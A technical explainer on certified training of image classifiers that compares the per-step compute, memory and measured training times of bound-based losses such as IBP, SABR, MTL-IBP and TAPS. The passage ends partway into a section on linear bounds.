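# Computational and memory cost of bound-based training losses

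## What a bound-based loss computes and how its cost is counted

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that a separate program, a verifier, can later prove that small changes to an input leave the network's prediction unchanged. Nearly all of the work concerns image classifiers. An ordinary classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel an adversarial example, a copy whose pixels differ by amounts that no viewer would notice. Attack programs search for these examples, but a failed search does not prove that none exist. Certified training aims for proof, so every training step minimises a bound-based loss, which is computed from bounds on the network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. This takes more computation than the ordinary loss at a single input.

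The region is usually a box around the training image. Each input value may move up or down by at most ε, the perturbation radius. On pixels with 256 brightness levels, ε = 8/255 allows a shift of eight levels in every pixel at once. Ordinary training looks for network parameters θ that make the loss L small on average over examples (x, y), where x is the image and y its label. Robust training looks for parameters that make the loss small at the worst point of each box:

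min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here δ is the change to the image and ‖δ‖∞ is its largest entry in absolute value. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, credit this min-max formulation to Madry and colleagues (2018). The outer minimisation uses ordinary gradient descent. The inner maximisation is difficult because the loss has many local peaks as a function of the input, and finding the highest one is NP-hard. Every known exact method takes time exponential in the size of the network in the worst case, and training would require solving the problem again for every example at every step.

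Practical methods therefore replace the inner maximum with something easier to compute. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) sorts these methods by whether they under-approximate the worst-case loss, as adversarial training does, or over-approximate it, as certified training does.

Adversarial training mostly uses the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack. The attack starts at a random point in the box, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, takes a step that raises the loss, clips the result back into the box, and repeats. The final loss comes from an actual input in the box, so it is a lower bound on the maximum loss there. Reducing this lower bound can still leave the maximum high. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) note in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that failing to find a harmful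 change does not prove that none exists.

A verifier approaches the maximum from above. It computes a set that contains every output the network can produce on the box, usually a larger set than the true one, and takes the worst loss over that set. Nothing reachable lies outside the set, so the result is an upper bound:

loss at the attack's point ≤ worst loss in the box ≤ loss computed from the verifier's bounds

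Training can minimise the right-hand side, and the worst-case loss then ends up no higher than the resulting bound. Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate this when they write that it also guarantees a minimal worst-case loss, because the parameters with the lowest bound need not have the lowest worst-case loss. A loose bound can also steer training towards networks that are easy to bound but not very accurate. How loose a bound is depends on the network as well as the bounding method. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that a bound that is weak on networks in general can become tight on a network trained to minimise it.

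A verifier proves robustness on the finished network, whatever loss trained it, so there is some freedom in the choice of loss. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) distinguish methods that train on a true upper bound from methods that train on an approximation which may fall below the worst loss. In *CTBENCH*, a code library and benchmark for certified training, they judge the approximations more effective. The approximations still compute bounds, for instance over a smaller box or in combination with an attack, so their costs should be included here too.

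### From margins to an upper bound on the loss

A classifier with K classes produces K scores and predicts the class with the highest. Write zₜ for the score of the true class and zᵢ for the score of some other class i. The margin against class i is mᵢ = zₜ − zᵢ. The prediction survives every change in the box exactly when all K − 1 margins stay positive throughout the box, and a verifier certifies it by finding a positive lower bound for each of them. (Some papers subtract the other way round and ask for negative upper bounds, which comes to the same thing.)

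Bounding the difference between two scores directly can give a tighter result than bounding each score separately. Suppose the true class scores 2 + s and a rival scores 1 + s, where s is an internal quantity that ranges from −1 to 1 over the box. The margin is always 1. Separate bounds give at least 1 for the true class and at most 2 for the rival, which guarantees only a margin of at least −1, so the proof fails even though the true class always scores higher. Zhang and colleagues write the margins as a product Cz, where z is the vector of scores and C is a "specification matrix" with one row per class. The row for class i has +1 in the true class's column and −1 in column i, and the row for the true class is all zeros. A verifier then bounds the K entries of Cz.

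The step from margins to a loss takes a few lines. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. Dividing numerator and denominator by exp(zₜ) leaves an expression in the margins alone:

L = −log( exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zᵢ) ) = log( 1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ) )

The first sum runs over all K classes and the second over the K − 1 wrong ones. Now let bᵢ be a lower bound on the margin against class i, so that bᵢ ≤ mᵢ(x′) for every image x′ in the box. Then exp(−mᵢ(x′)) ≤ exp(−bᵢ). Summing over the wrong classes and taking the logarithm both preserve the order, so

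L(x′) ≤ log( 1 + Σ exp(−bᵢ) ) for every x′ in the box.

The right-hand side does not depend on x′, so the inequality also holds at the worst x′. The training program passes the negated bounds to the ordinary cross-entropy function as scores, with 0 for the true class.

Wong and Kolter (2018) prove the general result in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. Their theorem covers any loss that is monotone in the scores and unchanged by adding a constant to all of them, which includes the hinge loss and the count of errors. They also observe that every term of their bound is differentiable, including the bounds on the hidden neurons. Training requires this as much as a valid bound, because the gradient must pass back through the whole bound computation to reach the weights.

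Suppose an image in a three-class problem has margins 3 and 1, which give an ordinary loss of about 0.35, and the verifier's lower bounds on those margins over the box are 2 and −0.5. The bound-based loss is then log(1 + e⁻² + e⁰·⁵), or about 1.02. Its gradient is about twelve times as large for the negative bound as for the positive one, so training focuses mostly on the class that blocks the certificate. If an example's bound-based loss is below log 2, about 0.69, the exponentials sum to less than 1, so every bound bᵢ must be positive and the example is provably safe. A provably safe example can still have a loss above log 2. For example, with ten classes and all bounds barely above zero, the loss is near log 10.

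The bound can exceed the true worst loss even when the verifier finds each minimum margin exactly, because the minima may come from different altered images. One image may minimise the margin against "cat" and another may minimise the margin against "truck", but the formula combines the two minima as if a single image had produced both. With only two classes there is a single margin, so this excess disappears. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) introduced loss fusion, which treats the loss as one more layer of the network and bounds it directly, without separate margins.

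### Unstable neurons, the test network and the datasets

How tight the margin bounds are, and how much computation and memory they need, depends largely on the network's non-linear units. In most of this literature these are ReLUs (rectified linear units), which return their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit's input has lower bound l and upper bound u over the box. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) calls the unit active if l ≥ 0, since it then returns its input unchanged, and inactive if u ≤ 0, since it then returns zero. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable, meaning the bounds don't rule out that some images in the box switch it on and others switch it off.

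Active and inactive units are linear over the box. If a network had only these, each margin would be a linear function of the change, mᵢ(x) + a·δ for some vector a. Its minimum over the box would be mᵢ(x) − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a's entries, with no search needed. But n unstable units allow up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, each with its own linear function. Exact verifiers use branch and bound, which splits unstable neurons into cases and bounds each case. This takes too much computation for a training step, which instead covers all the patterns at once with a relaxation, such as an interval of possible values for each neuron or a pair of straight lines that enclose the bend of each ReLU. A larger ε tends to make more units unstable, which loosens the relaxation.

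Whether a unit counts as unstable depends on the computed bounds l and u. Loose bounds classify some units as unstable even though no image in the box can switch them. Mao and colleagues note that computing the exact share of unstable units is NP-complete. They estimate it by feeding randomly perturbed images to the network and counting the units that change state, which can only undercount, whereas interval bounds can only overcount. The computed bounds, rather than the exact share, matter for cost because they determine which units a method has to relax or split.

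Most comparisons of training methods use Shi and colleagues' version of a single network, CNN7, which Kaulen and colleagues call the field's "de facto" standard. It has seven convolutional and linear layers. All but the last are followed by batch normalisation, which rescales the layer's outputs to a stable mean and spread, and then by ReLUs. Mao and colleagues report that CNN7 has more than ten million parameters, which is large for a network meant to be verified but small compared with current image models. On TinyImageNet, they double the stride of the last convolution so that it produces fewer outputs and requires less computation.

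MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) have 10 classes each, TinyImageNet has 200, and ImageNet has 1,000. Some methods do separate work for every margin, so they need more computation when there are more classes. Time or memory proportional to the number of classes, K, rises twentyfold from CIFAR-10 to TinyImageNet and a hundredfold from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, even without larger images or networks. The usual radii are 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST on a scale from 0 to 1, 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 1/255 for TinyImageNet. Gowal and colleagues trained on a downscaled ImageNet in 2018, but the comparisons by Mao and colleagues and by Kaulen and colleagues go no further than TinyImageNet.

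### Counting the cost

The computing bill for a certified network has a training part and a verification part:

total cost = (cost per step × steps per run × tuning runs) + (verification cost per network × networks verified)

A step is one update of the weights from one batch of examples. The number of steps in a run is the number of epochs (passes through the training set) times the number of batches per epoch. A tuning run is a complete training run with one choice of settings, such as the learning rate, the relative weight of ordinary and bound-based loss, and the length of the warm-up, during which ε rises from zero to its target. Some methods use a bound during warm-up that takes more computation than the one they use afterwards, so the total computation for a run is the sum over its phases.

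Papers often report only the computation per step, which can mislead readers about the total. Shi and colleagues observe that the leading methods of their time used about as much computation per batch as standard training, but still required a lot overall because they needed very long warm-up schedules to train stably. Tuning multiplies the total further. The computation for verification grows with the number of networks checked, regardless of how many steps it took to train them. Kaulen and colleagues consider it infeasible to run exact verification on every configuration in a tuning search, so they rank configurations using bounds that are quick to compute and run the exact verifier only on a selection of the best.

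Certified training exists because ordinary networks are too hard to verify, so using more compute during training may reduce the compute needed for proofs later. Conversely, a training method that uses little compute can produce a network that only a compute-intensive verifier can certify.

The natural unit for measuring computation time is T, the time of one ordinary training step on one batch, which consists of a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient. Mao and colleagues use this unit to compare methods. Adversarial training with M attack steps takes (M + 1)T per batch, because each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass and the weight update needs one more. These counts are approximate. An attack step takes somewhat less than T because it needs the gradient only for the input, not for the weights, while a bound computation may use the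 hardware less efficiently than the standard operations for which GPU libraries are optimised. T also changes with the network, the batch size and the GPU, so a multiple of T only compares a method with ordinary training on the same equipment, and the hours have to be measured.

A training step is limited by GPU memory as well as time. When a network only classifies an image, the program can discard each layer's values as soon as it has computed the next layer. During training, it has to keep them for the backward pass. For a linear layer h = Wz + b with input z and weights W, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is g zᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to h. This product uses the same z that the forward pass computed, but g is available only after the forward pass has reached the loss and the backward pass has returned to that layer. The first layer's input is therefore stored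 longest, and when the loss is computed, the stored values of all the layers are in memory at once. The amount grows with the number of neurons and with the batch size.

A bound-based loss adds its own intermediate results to this store, because the gradient must pass through them too. Interval bounds keep a lower and an upper value for each neuron, where ordinary training keeps one. Linear bounds keep a row of coefficients for each output they bound, so K margins require K rows per image at every layer the computation crosses. If the total exceeds the GPU's memory, the batch has to shrink or the computation has to be spread over more devices, regardless of T.

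## Interval bounds, alone and combined with adversarial attacks

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes less computation than any other common way of bounding a network's margins. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer, from the input to the scores. Each layer's bounds form a box that contains every output the layer can produce from inputs in the previous box. Mao and colleagues judge IBP the most effective relaxation for training even though it is the least precise, and every certified training method in their benchmark uses it in some form.

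### One layer in midpoint and radius form

Suppose the inputs z of a linear layer h = Wz + b lie between l and u. Gowal and colleagues rewrite this range as a midpoint μ and a radius r, and send the two through the layer separately:

μ = (u + l)/2 and r = (u − l)/2

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

l′ = μ′ − r′ and u′ = μ′ + r′

Here |W| is the matrix of absolute values of the weights. Any input in the box has the form μ + d, where each dⱼ lies between −rⱼ and rⱼ. The output of a neuron with weights wⱼ then differs from its midpoint by Σ wⱼdⱼ. This sum is largest when each dⱼ is rⱼ for positive wⱼ and −rⱼ for negative wⱼ, which gives the neuron's radius, Σ |wⱼ|rⱼ. The range of each neuron is therefore exact for a single linear layer.

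The ReLU that follows never decreases as its input grows, so the program applies it to l′ and u′ to get the output range, from ReLU(l′) to ReLU(u′). The program then converts these two ends back to a midpoint and a radius for the next layer. The same method works for other increasing functions, such as the sigmoid.

The conversions save matrix products. Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp*, write the upper bound directly as W⁺u + W⁻l + b, where W⁺ holds the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. This takes two products, and the lower bound takes two more. The midpoint form gives the same bounds with two products in total and a few additions per neuron, which take little time by comparison.

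For example, suppose two inputs have the values 0.5 and 0.2 and a radius of ε = 0.1, and a layer has two neurons that compute x₁ − 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂. The midpoints after the linear part are 0.1 and 0.7. The radii are 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 and 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the neurons range from −0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.5 to 0.9. The first neuron is unstable and the second is active. After the ReLU, the first output h₁ ranges from 0 to 0.4, and the second output h₂ still ranges from 0.5 to 0.9.

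Now suppose the true class scores 2h₂ and a rival class scores h₁ + h₂. Bounding the two scores separately gives a lower bound of −0.3 on the margin. Gowal and colleagues fold the subtraction into the last linear layer, so the layer computes the margin h₂ − h₁ directly and the lower bound becomes 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

The true minimum of the margin is 0.3. The interval bound is lower because it combines the lowest h₂ (0.5, reached only at x₁ = 0.4) with the highest h₁ (0.4, reached only at x₁ = 0.6), and no single input produces both. Interval bounds do not capture how neurons vary together, so this kind of error can occur at every layer after the first.

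### Why a step takes about 2T for any number of classes

Matrix products and convolutions take up most of the time in a training step, so counting them gives an estimate of the compute IBP needs. An ordinary forward pass multiplies by each layer's weight matrix W once. An interval pass multiplies by W for the midpoints and by |W| for the radii, so it amounts to two forward passes, as Gowal and colleagues point out.

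The backward pass doubles in the same way. Write gᵤ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the new midpoints μ′ and gᵣ for the gradient with respect to the new radii r′. The gradient for the weights is then

gᵤμᵀ + sign(W) ⊙ (gᵣrᵀ)

where ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The layer also passes Wᵀgᵤ and |W|ᵀgᵣ down to the layer below. Ordinary training needs one product of each type, and the interval loss needs two. With twice the products in both directions, a step takes 2T, and this is the figure that Mao and colleagues give.

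The number of classes K does not appear because the interval pass carries two values per neuron regardless of the number of margins. Only the last layer has K rows, as in ordinary training. Folding the margins into that layer changes the radius for class i to Σ |wₜⱼ − wᵢⱼ|rⱼ, where wₜ and wᵢ are the weight rows of the true class and of class i. The program must compute these differences separately for each label in the batch, but the number of operations per image remains proportional to the size of the last layer.

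Gowal and colleagues' run on downscaled ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, benefited from this. The computation was feasible, but their network, trained on 64 × 64 pixel images, still had a verified error of 93.87% at ε = 1/255, compared with 99.9% for a classifier that always gives the same answer. They describe it as the first provably robust model on that dataset.

Other papers give a higher figure than 2T for IBP. Boopathy and colleagues put it at three times standard training, because they include the ordinary pass on the unchanged image. Gowal and colleagues need that pass because their loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the interval loss. The weight of the ordinary loss starts at 1 and typically falls to one half. Mao and colleagues' best settings for IBP gave the ordinary loss no weight. Even these runs need a forward pass on the unchanged images, because batch normalisation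 takes its averages from them. The 2T formula leaves this pass out.

Training on interval bounds takes little compute per step but becomes harder as networks get deeper. In the product Wμ, positive and negative terms partly cancel, but in |W|r every term is positive, so the radii tend to grow from layer to layer. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, measured the interval loss of untrained networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 24/255. It was about 11,000 for a five-layer network, 870,000 for CNN7, and 2 × 10¹⁶ for PreActResNet18, an 18-layer network with shortcut connections. They could not train PreActResNet18 on the interval loss alone with the short schedule commonly used for it.

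On shallower networks, training can make up for the looseness of interval bounds. Gowal and colleagues reduced the best verified error from 19.32% to 8.05% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, and from 78.22% to 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The earlier results came from methods with tighter bounds and slower training steps. These gains made IBP the baseline, and later work has tried either to reduce its compute and memory use further or to use more time to improve its accuracy.

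### SingleProp: one extra pass instead of two

IBP computes two values per neuron in addition to the ordinary activation. SingleProp, the method of Boopathy and colleagues, computes one. It takes the ordinary activation as the centre of each range and propagates only a half-width v, which starts at ε. A linear layer multiplies the half-width by |W|, as in IBP. At a ReLU whose ordinary input is z, the simpler version of the method, SingleProp-Zero, uses three cases:

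- if the neuron is active, the half-width stays v;
- if the neuron is inactive, it becomes 0;
- if the neuron is unstable, it becomes (z + v)/2.

In the unstable case, the output ranges from 0 to z + v, and SingleProp uses the same half-width as IBP, (z + v)/2. It approximates the centre of this range with the ordinary output, ReLU(z), where IBP would use (z + v)/2. In the example above, the first neuron has z = 0.1 and v = 0.3, so SingleProp gives its output a half-width of 0.2 around 0.1, which is a range from −0.1 to 0.3. The input (0.6, 0.1) produces 0.4, which is outside this range.

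SingleProp therefore gives up the guarantee that the training loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Boopathy and colleagues consider this acceptable because the proof comes from a separate verifier. They also measured the distance between the two centres relative to the width of the range. On small MNIST networks, it averaged 0.018 after IBP training and 0.003 after SingleProp training. These networks had finished training, so the measurements do not establish how good the approximation is while the weights are still changing quickly.

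A second version, SingleProp-FastLin, imitates a verifier that encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. This version uses a half-width of ¾v + ½z − z²/(4v) for each unstable neuron, and the rest of the computation is the same.

With the ordinary pass included, SingleProp needs two forward and two backward passes where IBP needs three of each. This should make it 1.5 times as fast. The measured gain was usually larger:

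| Network and radius | IBP, seconds per epoch | SingleProp, seconds per epoch | IBP, certified accuracy | SingleProp, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.3, small | 6.3 | 4.0 | 84.82% | 82.93% |
| MNIST 0.3, medium | 15.0 | 7.1 | 88.63% | 86.05% |
| MNIST 0.3, wide | 87.7 | 53.1 | 89.35% | 87.59% |
| CIFAR-10 8/255, small | 14.8 | 7.2 | 25.99% | 24.51% |
| CIFAR-10 8/255, large | 43.7 | 21.6 | 25.68% | 21.94% |

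The loss of certified accuracy ranges from 1.5 to 3.7 percentage points and is largest on the large CIFAR-10 network. Part of this loss may come from the choice of verifier, since Boopathy and colleagues certified both sets of networks with interval bounds, which favours networks trained on interval bounds. They also gave both methods the same number of epochs, so the comparison does not show how much accuracy IBP would lose if it ran for half as many, which matters for anyone with a fixed budget.

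### ForwAbs: penalising the width alone

De Palma and colleagues introduced ForwAbs, which simplifies the interval computation further. They wanted to use attacks of a single gradient step to train networks that withstand attacks in practice, with or without a proof. Such training sometimes leads to what they call catastrophic overfitting, where the network learns to resist the single-step attack but loses nearly all its resistance to longer attacks. Keeping the interval bounds narrow can prevent this, but computing them takes two forward passes, a large addition when the attack has only one step.

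ForwAbs replaces the bounds with an estimate of their total width. For a network with n linear layers, it computes

δ₁ = 2ε|W₁|**1**, then δₖ = |Wₖ|δₖ₋₁ for each later layer

and adds the sum of the entries of δₙ, multiplied by a small coefficient, to the loss at the attack's point. The symbol **1** stands for a vector of ones. The recursion has no ReLUs in it, so it treats every neuron as active.

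A ReLU can only narrow a range or leave it unchanged, so δₙ is never smaller than the width of the interval bounds and can be much larger. In the example, the first neuron's range has width 0.6 before the ReLU and 0.4 after it, and ForwAbs passes on the full 0.6. When a neuron is inactive, IBP passes on zero width, while ForwAbs still passes on the full width from before the ReLU.

ForwAbs also omits the midpoints, so it contains no information about the margins. It penalises wide bounds equally on an image that the network classifies by a large margin and on one close to the decision boundary. Because the formula does not contain the image, a single vector is enough for a whole batch.

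De Palma and colleagues count the computation required as one network evaluation and describe the added training time as minimal. They timed the methods on one type of GPU, using a single-step attack. MTL-IBP, which adds the full interval loss to the same attack, took only slightly less time than adversarial training with a five-step attack.

The accuracy results depend strongly on the radius. With CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ForwAbs classified 37.9% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Training with the single-step attack alone reached 37.8%, so the extra term made no clear difference. Interval bounds certified none of the ForwAbs network's predictions. The IBP network classified only 29.4% of images correctly under attack, but interval bounds certified 29.0%. At 24/255, the single-step method fell to 0.2% under attack, while ForwAbs reached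 14.4% and IBP 16.7%.

ForwAbs can also produce interval certificates if its coefficient is large enough. On a five-layer network, De Palma and colleagues first chose a coefficient of 10, which gave high interval-certified accuracy but poor accuracy under attack. They later settled on 10⁻⁸ for that network, and on 10⁻²⁴ for PreActResNet18 on the same dataset. Searching over so many orders of magnitude could use up some of the time ForwAbs saves in each step.

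### SABR: interval bounds on a smaller box

The strongest methods in the benchmark of Mao and colleagues take more time per step than IBP. Training on interval bounds over the full box forces the network to keep its interval radii small everywhere, which lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Mixed losses constrain the radii less because they use an adversarial attack for part of the estimate.

SABR, which Müller and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the attack to decide where to place a smaller box. One training step runs as follows:

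1. A PGD attack takes M gradient steps inside the full box of radius ε and returns a harmful image.
2. The program chooses a fraction λ between 0 and 1 and moves the harmful image towards the original, just far enough that a box of radius λε around it fits inside the full box.
3. IBP computes margin bounds over this small box, and the cross-entropy of those bounds is the loss.

Mao and colleagues used λ = 0.7 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, which gives the small box a radius of 5.6/255 and lets its centre lie at most 2.4/255 from the original image in any pixel. For the smaller perturbation radius of 2/255, they trained with ε = 3/255 and λ = 0.1, so the interval bounds covered a radius of 0.3/255. In that setting, SABR also multiplies the output range of every ReLU by 0.8.

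The loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss over the small box, but not over the full box, because a worse image may lie outside the small one. The M attack steps take MT and the interval loss takes 2T, for a total of (M + 2)T. As with IBP, the cost does not depend on K.

### MTL-IBP: a weighted sum of two losses

MTL-IBP keeps the full box and mixes the two losses afterwards:

L = (1 − τ) · (loss at the attack's point) + τ · (interval loss over the full box)

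The coefficient τ sets the balance, and changing it does not affect the computation or memory required. Mao and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best for the larger radii (0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10), while the best values for the smaller radii were between 0.01 and 0.05.

A related loss, Exp-IBP, instead raises the two losses to the powers 1 − τ and τ and multiplies the results. It needs the same passes through the network. De Palma and colleagues found that it works better with the very large interval losses of deep networks. On PreActResNet18 at 8/255, interval bounds certified almost 20% of predictions after Exp-IBP training and practically none after MTL-IBP training.

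Mao and colleagues list the cost of MTL-IBP as (M + 2)T, the same as for SABR, but its parts add up to (M + 3)T, with (M + 1)T for adversarial training and 2T for the interval loss. SABR takes one T less because it has no separate loss at the point the attack finds. The difference hardly matters for a long attack, but with a single step it raises the estimate for MTL-IBP from 3T to 4T.

Mao and colleagues found that MTL-IBP did best with one attack step in every setting except CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and that more steps reduced certified accuracy. They link the success of weak attacks to the small number of unstable neurons in certified networks. Each unstable neuron can bend the loss surface around an image, and with fewer bends, a single gradient gives a better estimate of where the loss is highest. On MNIST at 0.1, their IBP network had about a third as many unstable neurons as a network trained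 with EDAC, a recent adversarial training method.

### TAPS and STAPS: an attack inside the network

TAPS divides the network itself into two parts. Interval errors grow exponentially with depth, so TAPS uses IBP only for the earlier layers and a PGD attack for the later ones. One step runs as follows:

1. IBP passes the input box through the first part and produces a box of possible values for the hidden neurons at the cut.
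2. For each wrong class, a PGD attack searches this hidden box for the values that give that class the smallest margin.
3. The program puts the margins from these attacks into the cross-entropy loss.

The hidden box contains combinations of values that no image can produce, which makes the loss too high, but the attacks may miss the worst point in the box, which makes the loss too low. These errors partly cancel, and Mao and colleagues expect the result to be closer to the true worst-case loss than the result of either method alone.

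TAPS attacks each class separately because the hidden values that minimise one margin may leave another large. A single attack on the overall loss would find only one bad point, but verification depends on the worst point for each class.

These attacks bring the number of classes into the cost. Let t be the time of an ordinary training step on the first part alone, so that the second part takes T − t. The interval pass through the first part takes 2t. Each attack takes M steps on the second part, plus one more forward and backward pass for the margin it finds, which makes (M + 1)(T − t). With one attack per class, the total is

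2t + K(M + 1)(T − t)

Strictly, only the K − 1 wrong classes need an attack, but the formula rounds this up to K.

The position of the cut determines how much the factor K matters. Suppose K = 10 and M = 30. If the second part accounts for 1% of the computation, the attacks take 3.1T and the whole step takes about 5T. If it accounts for half, the attacks take 155T. With 200 classes and the same 30 attack steps, the attacks would take 62T even if the second part accounted for only 1%. Mao and colleagues accordingly placed the cut so that the second part contained a single ReLU layer in three of their five settings. In the other two, it contained three ReLU layers (MNIST at 0.1) and five (CIFAR-10 at 2/255).

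STAPS combines TAPS with SABR. It first attacks the whole network to place a small box inside the full one, then applies TAPS to the small box. Mao and colleagues add (M + 1)T to their count for TAPS to cover this attack. If they counted it as they do for SABR, it would add only MT, because the attack finds the box but contributes no loss of its own.

### Measured training times

Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 with every method and reported the total training time to two significant figures. Within each setting, all methods ran for the same number of epochs: 70 on MNIST, 160 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, and 240 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table gives the times in seconds and includes CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, which replaces the last stage of the interval computation with a tighter linear bound.

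| Method | Time per step | MNIST 0.1 | MNIST 0.3 | CIFAR-10 2/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 | TinyImageNet 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | | RTX 2080 Ti | RTX 2080 Ti | L4 | RTX 2080 Ti | L4 |
| PGD | (M + 1)T | 15,000 | 11,000 | 28,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
| EDAC | (M + 1)T | 31,000 | 22,000 | 130,000 | 130,000 | 200,000 |
| IBP | 2T | 2,100 | 2,600 | 12,000 | 11,000 | 67,000 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 4T | 5,600 | 5,400 | 27,000 | 21,000 | 200,000 |
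| SABR | (M + 2)T | 18,000 | 9,700 | 24,000 | 41,000 | 110,000 |
| MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T | 6,800 | 5,500 | 36,000 | 22,000 | 150,000 |
| TAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) | 38,000 | 7,100 | 110,000 | 33,000 | 280,000 |
| STAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) + (M + 1)T | 25,000 | 14,000 | 45,000 | 99,000 | 330,000 |

The times can be compared within a column but not across columns, because the settings ran on two types of GPU. For example, IBP on CIFAR-10 took about 75 seconds per epoch at 2/255 on the L4 and about 46 seconds at 8/255 on the RTX 2080 Ti, although the network and the number of images were the same and IBP's operation count does not depend on the radius.

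IBP was the fastest method in every column. It needed about three hours on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and less than 19 hours on TinyImageNet, where STAPS needed almost four days. In these runs, training with IBP's guaranteed bound took less time even than adversarial training with a thorough attack, which gives no guarantee.

For the times to be comparable with the formulas, M has to include every step of every restart. Mao and colleagues restarted each attack three times. They used 10 steps on MNIST at 0.1 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (M = 30), 5 on MNIST at 0.3 (M = 15), 8 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (M = 24) and 1 on TinyImageNet (M = 3). For MTL-IBP they used single-step attacks except on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so its M is 3 in every other setting. The next table divides each method's cost by that of IBP, first according to the formula and then as measured.

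| Setting | PGD: formula, measured | SABR: formula, measured | MTL-IBP: formula, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 15.5, 7.1 | 16, 8.6 | 2.5, 3.2 |
| MNIST 0.3 | 8, 4.2 | 8.5, 3.7 | 2.5, 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 12.5, 2.3 | 13, 2.0 | 13, 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 15.5, 5.8 | 16, 3.7 | 2.5, 2.0 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | 2, 1.5 | 2.5, 1.6 | 2.5, 2.2 |

The formulas are reasonably accurate for short attacks but inaccurate for long ones. With M = 3, the measured multiples are within a factor of about 1.5 of the formula. With M between 15 and 30, the formula overestimates them by a factor of roughly 2 to 6. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it predicts that SABR takes 16 times as long as IBP, but SABR took 41,000 seconds and IBP 11,000, a ratio of less than four.

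Attack steps skip the gradient for the weights, but that saves only about one of every three matrix products, so 30 steps would still take around 20T and SABR about 11 times as long as IBP. A slower interval pass can't explain the difference either. By the formulas, SABR should take one T more per step than PGD, yet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it finished in 41,000 seconds and PGD in 64,000. Mao and colleagues give no reason for the gap. They also report no time for standard training, which would have given the value of T and allowed a direct check of the 2T for IBP.

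EDAC, by contrast, was slower than expected from its formula. The formula is the same as PGD's, but EDAC took about twice as long as PGD in four settings and more than four times as long on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The formulas are a fair guide to what a method has to compute and how that grows with M and K, but a poor way to estimate how many hours a particular run will take.

Whether TAPS or STAPS is slower depends on the position of the cut. STAPS does everything TAPS does and adds an attack on the whole network, so with the same cut it should be slower. It was slower in the three settings where both methods attacked a single ReLU layer. TAPS was slower on MNIST at 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where it attacked three and five ReLU layers respectively while STAPS still attacked one. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, TAPS took 110,000 seconds and STAPS took 45,000.

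The benefit of the additional training time depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy was 35.28% for IBP and between 35.11% and 35.41% for the four mixed losses. These differences are no larger than the variation Mao and colleagues found between random seeds. However, the mixed losses improved accuracy on unchanged images, from 48.51% with IBP to 54.28% with MTL-IBP, in twice the training time.

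Certified accuracy itself improved at smaller radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it rose from 55.99% with IBP to 63.61% with SABR and 64.41% with MTL-IBP. SABR took twice as long to train as IBP, and MTL-IBP took three times as long. Both networks also took longer to verify. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP certified 27.73% of images, compared with 19.82% for IBP, and took a little over twice as long to train. STAPS certified only 22.31% and took more than twice as long to train as MTL-IBP.

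## Linear bounds and the cost of each extra output

Unlike interval bounds, linear bounds account for how neurons vary together. For each neuron or margin, the verifier finds a linear function of the input that stays below the true value everywhere in the box, and another that stays above it. When a later layer combines several neurons, the coefficients of these functions can cancel, as they do in the network itself. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* lists CROWN (2018) among the tightest of the efficient methods that relax one neuron at a time. However, the computation grows with the number of quantities the verifier has to bound.

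### Two lines around an unstable ReLU

Only unstable ReLUs need a relaxation. If the input z of such a unit ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the two lines are

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the bend at the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid.

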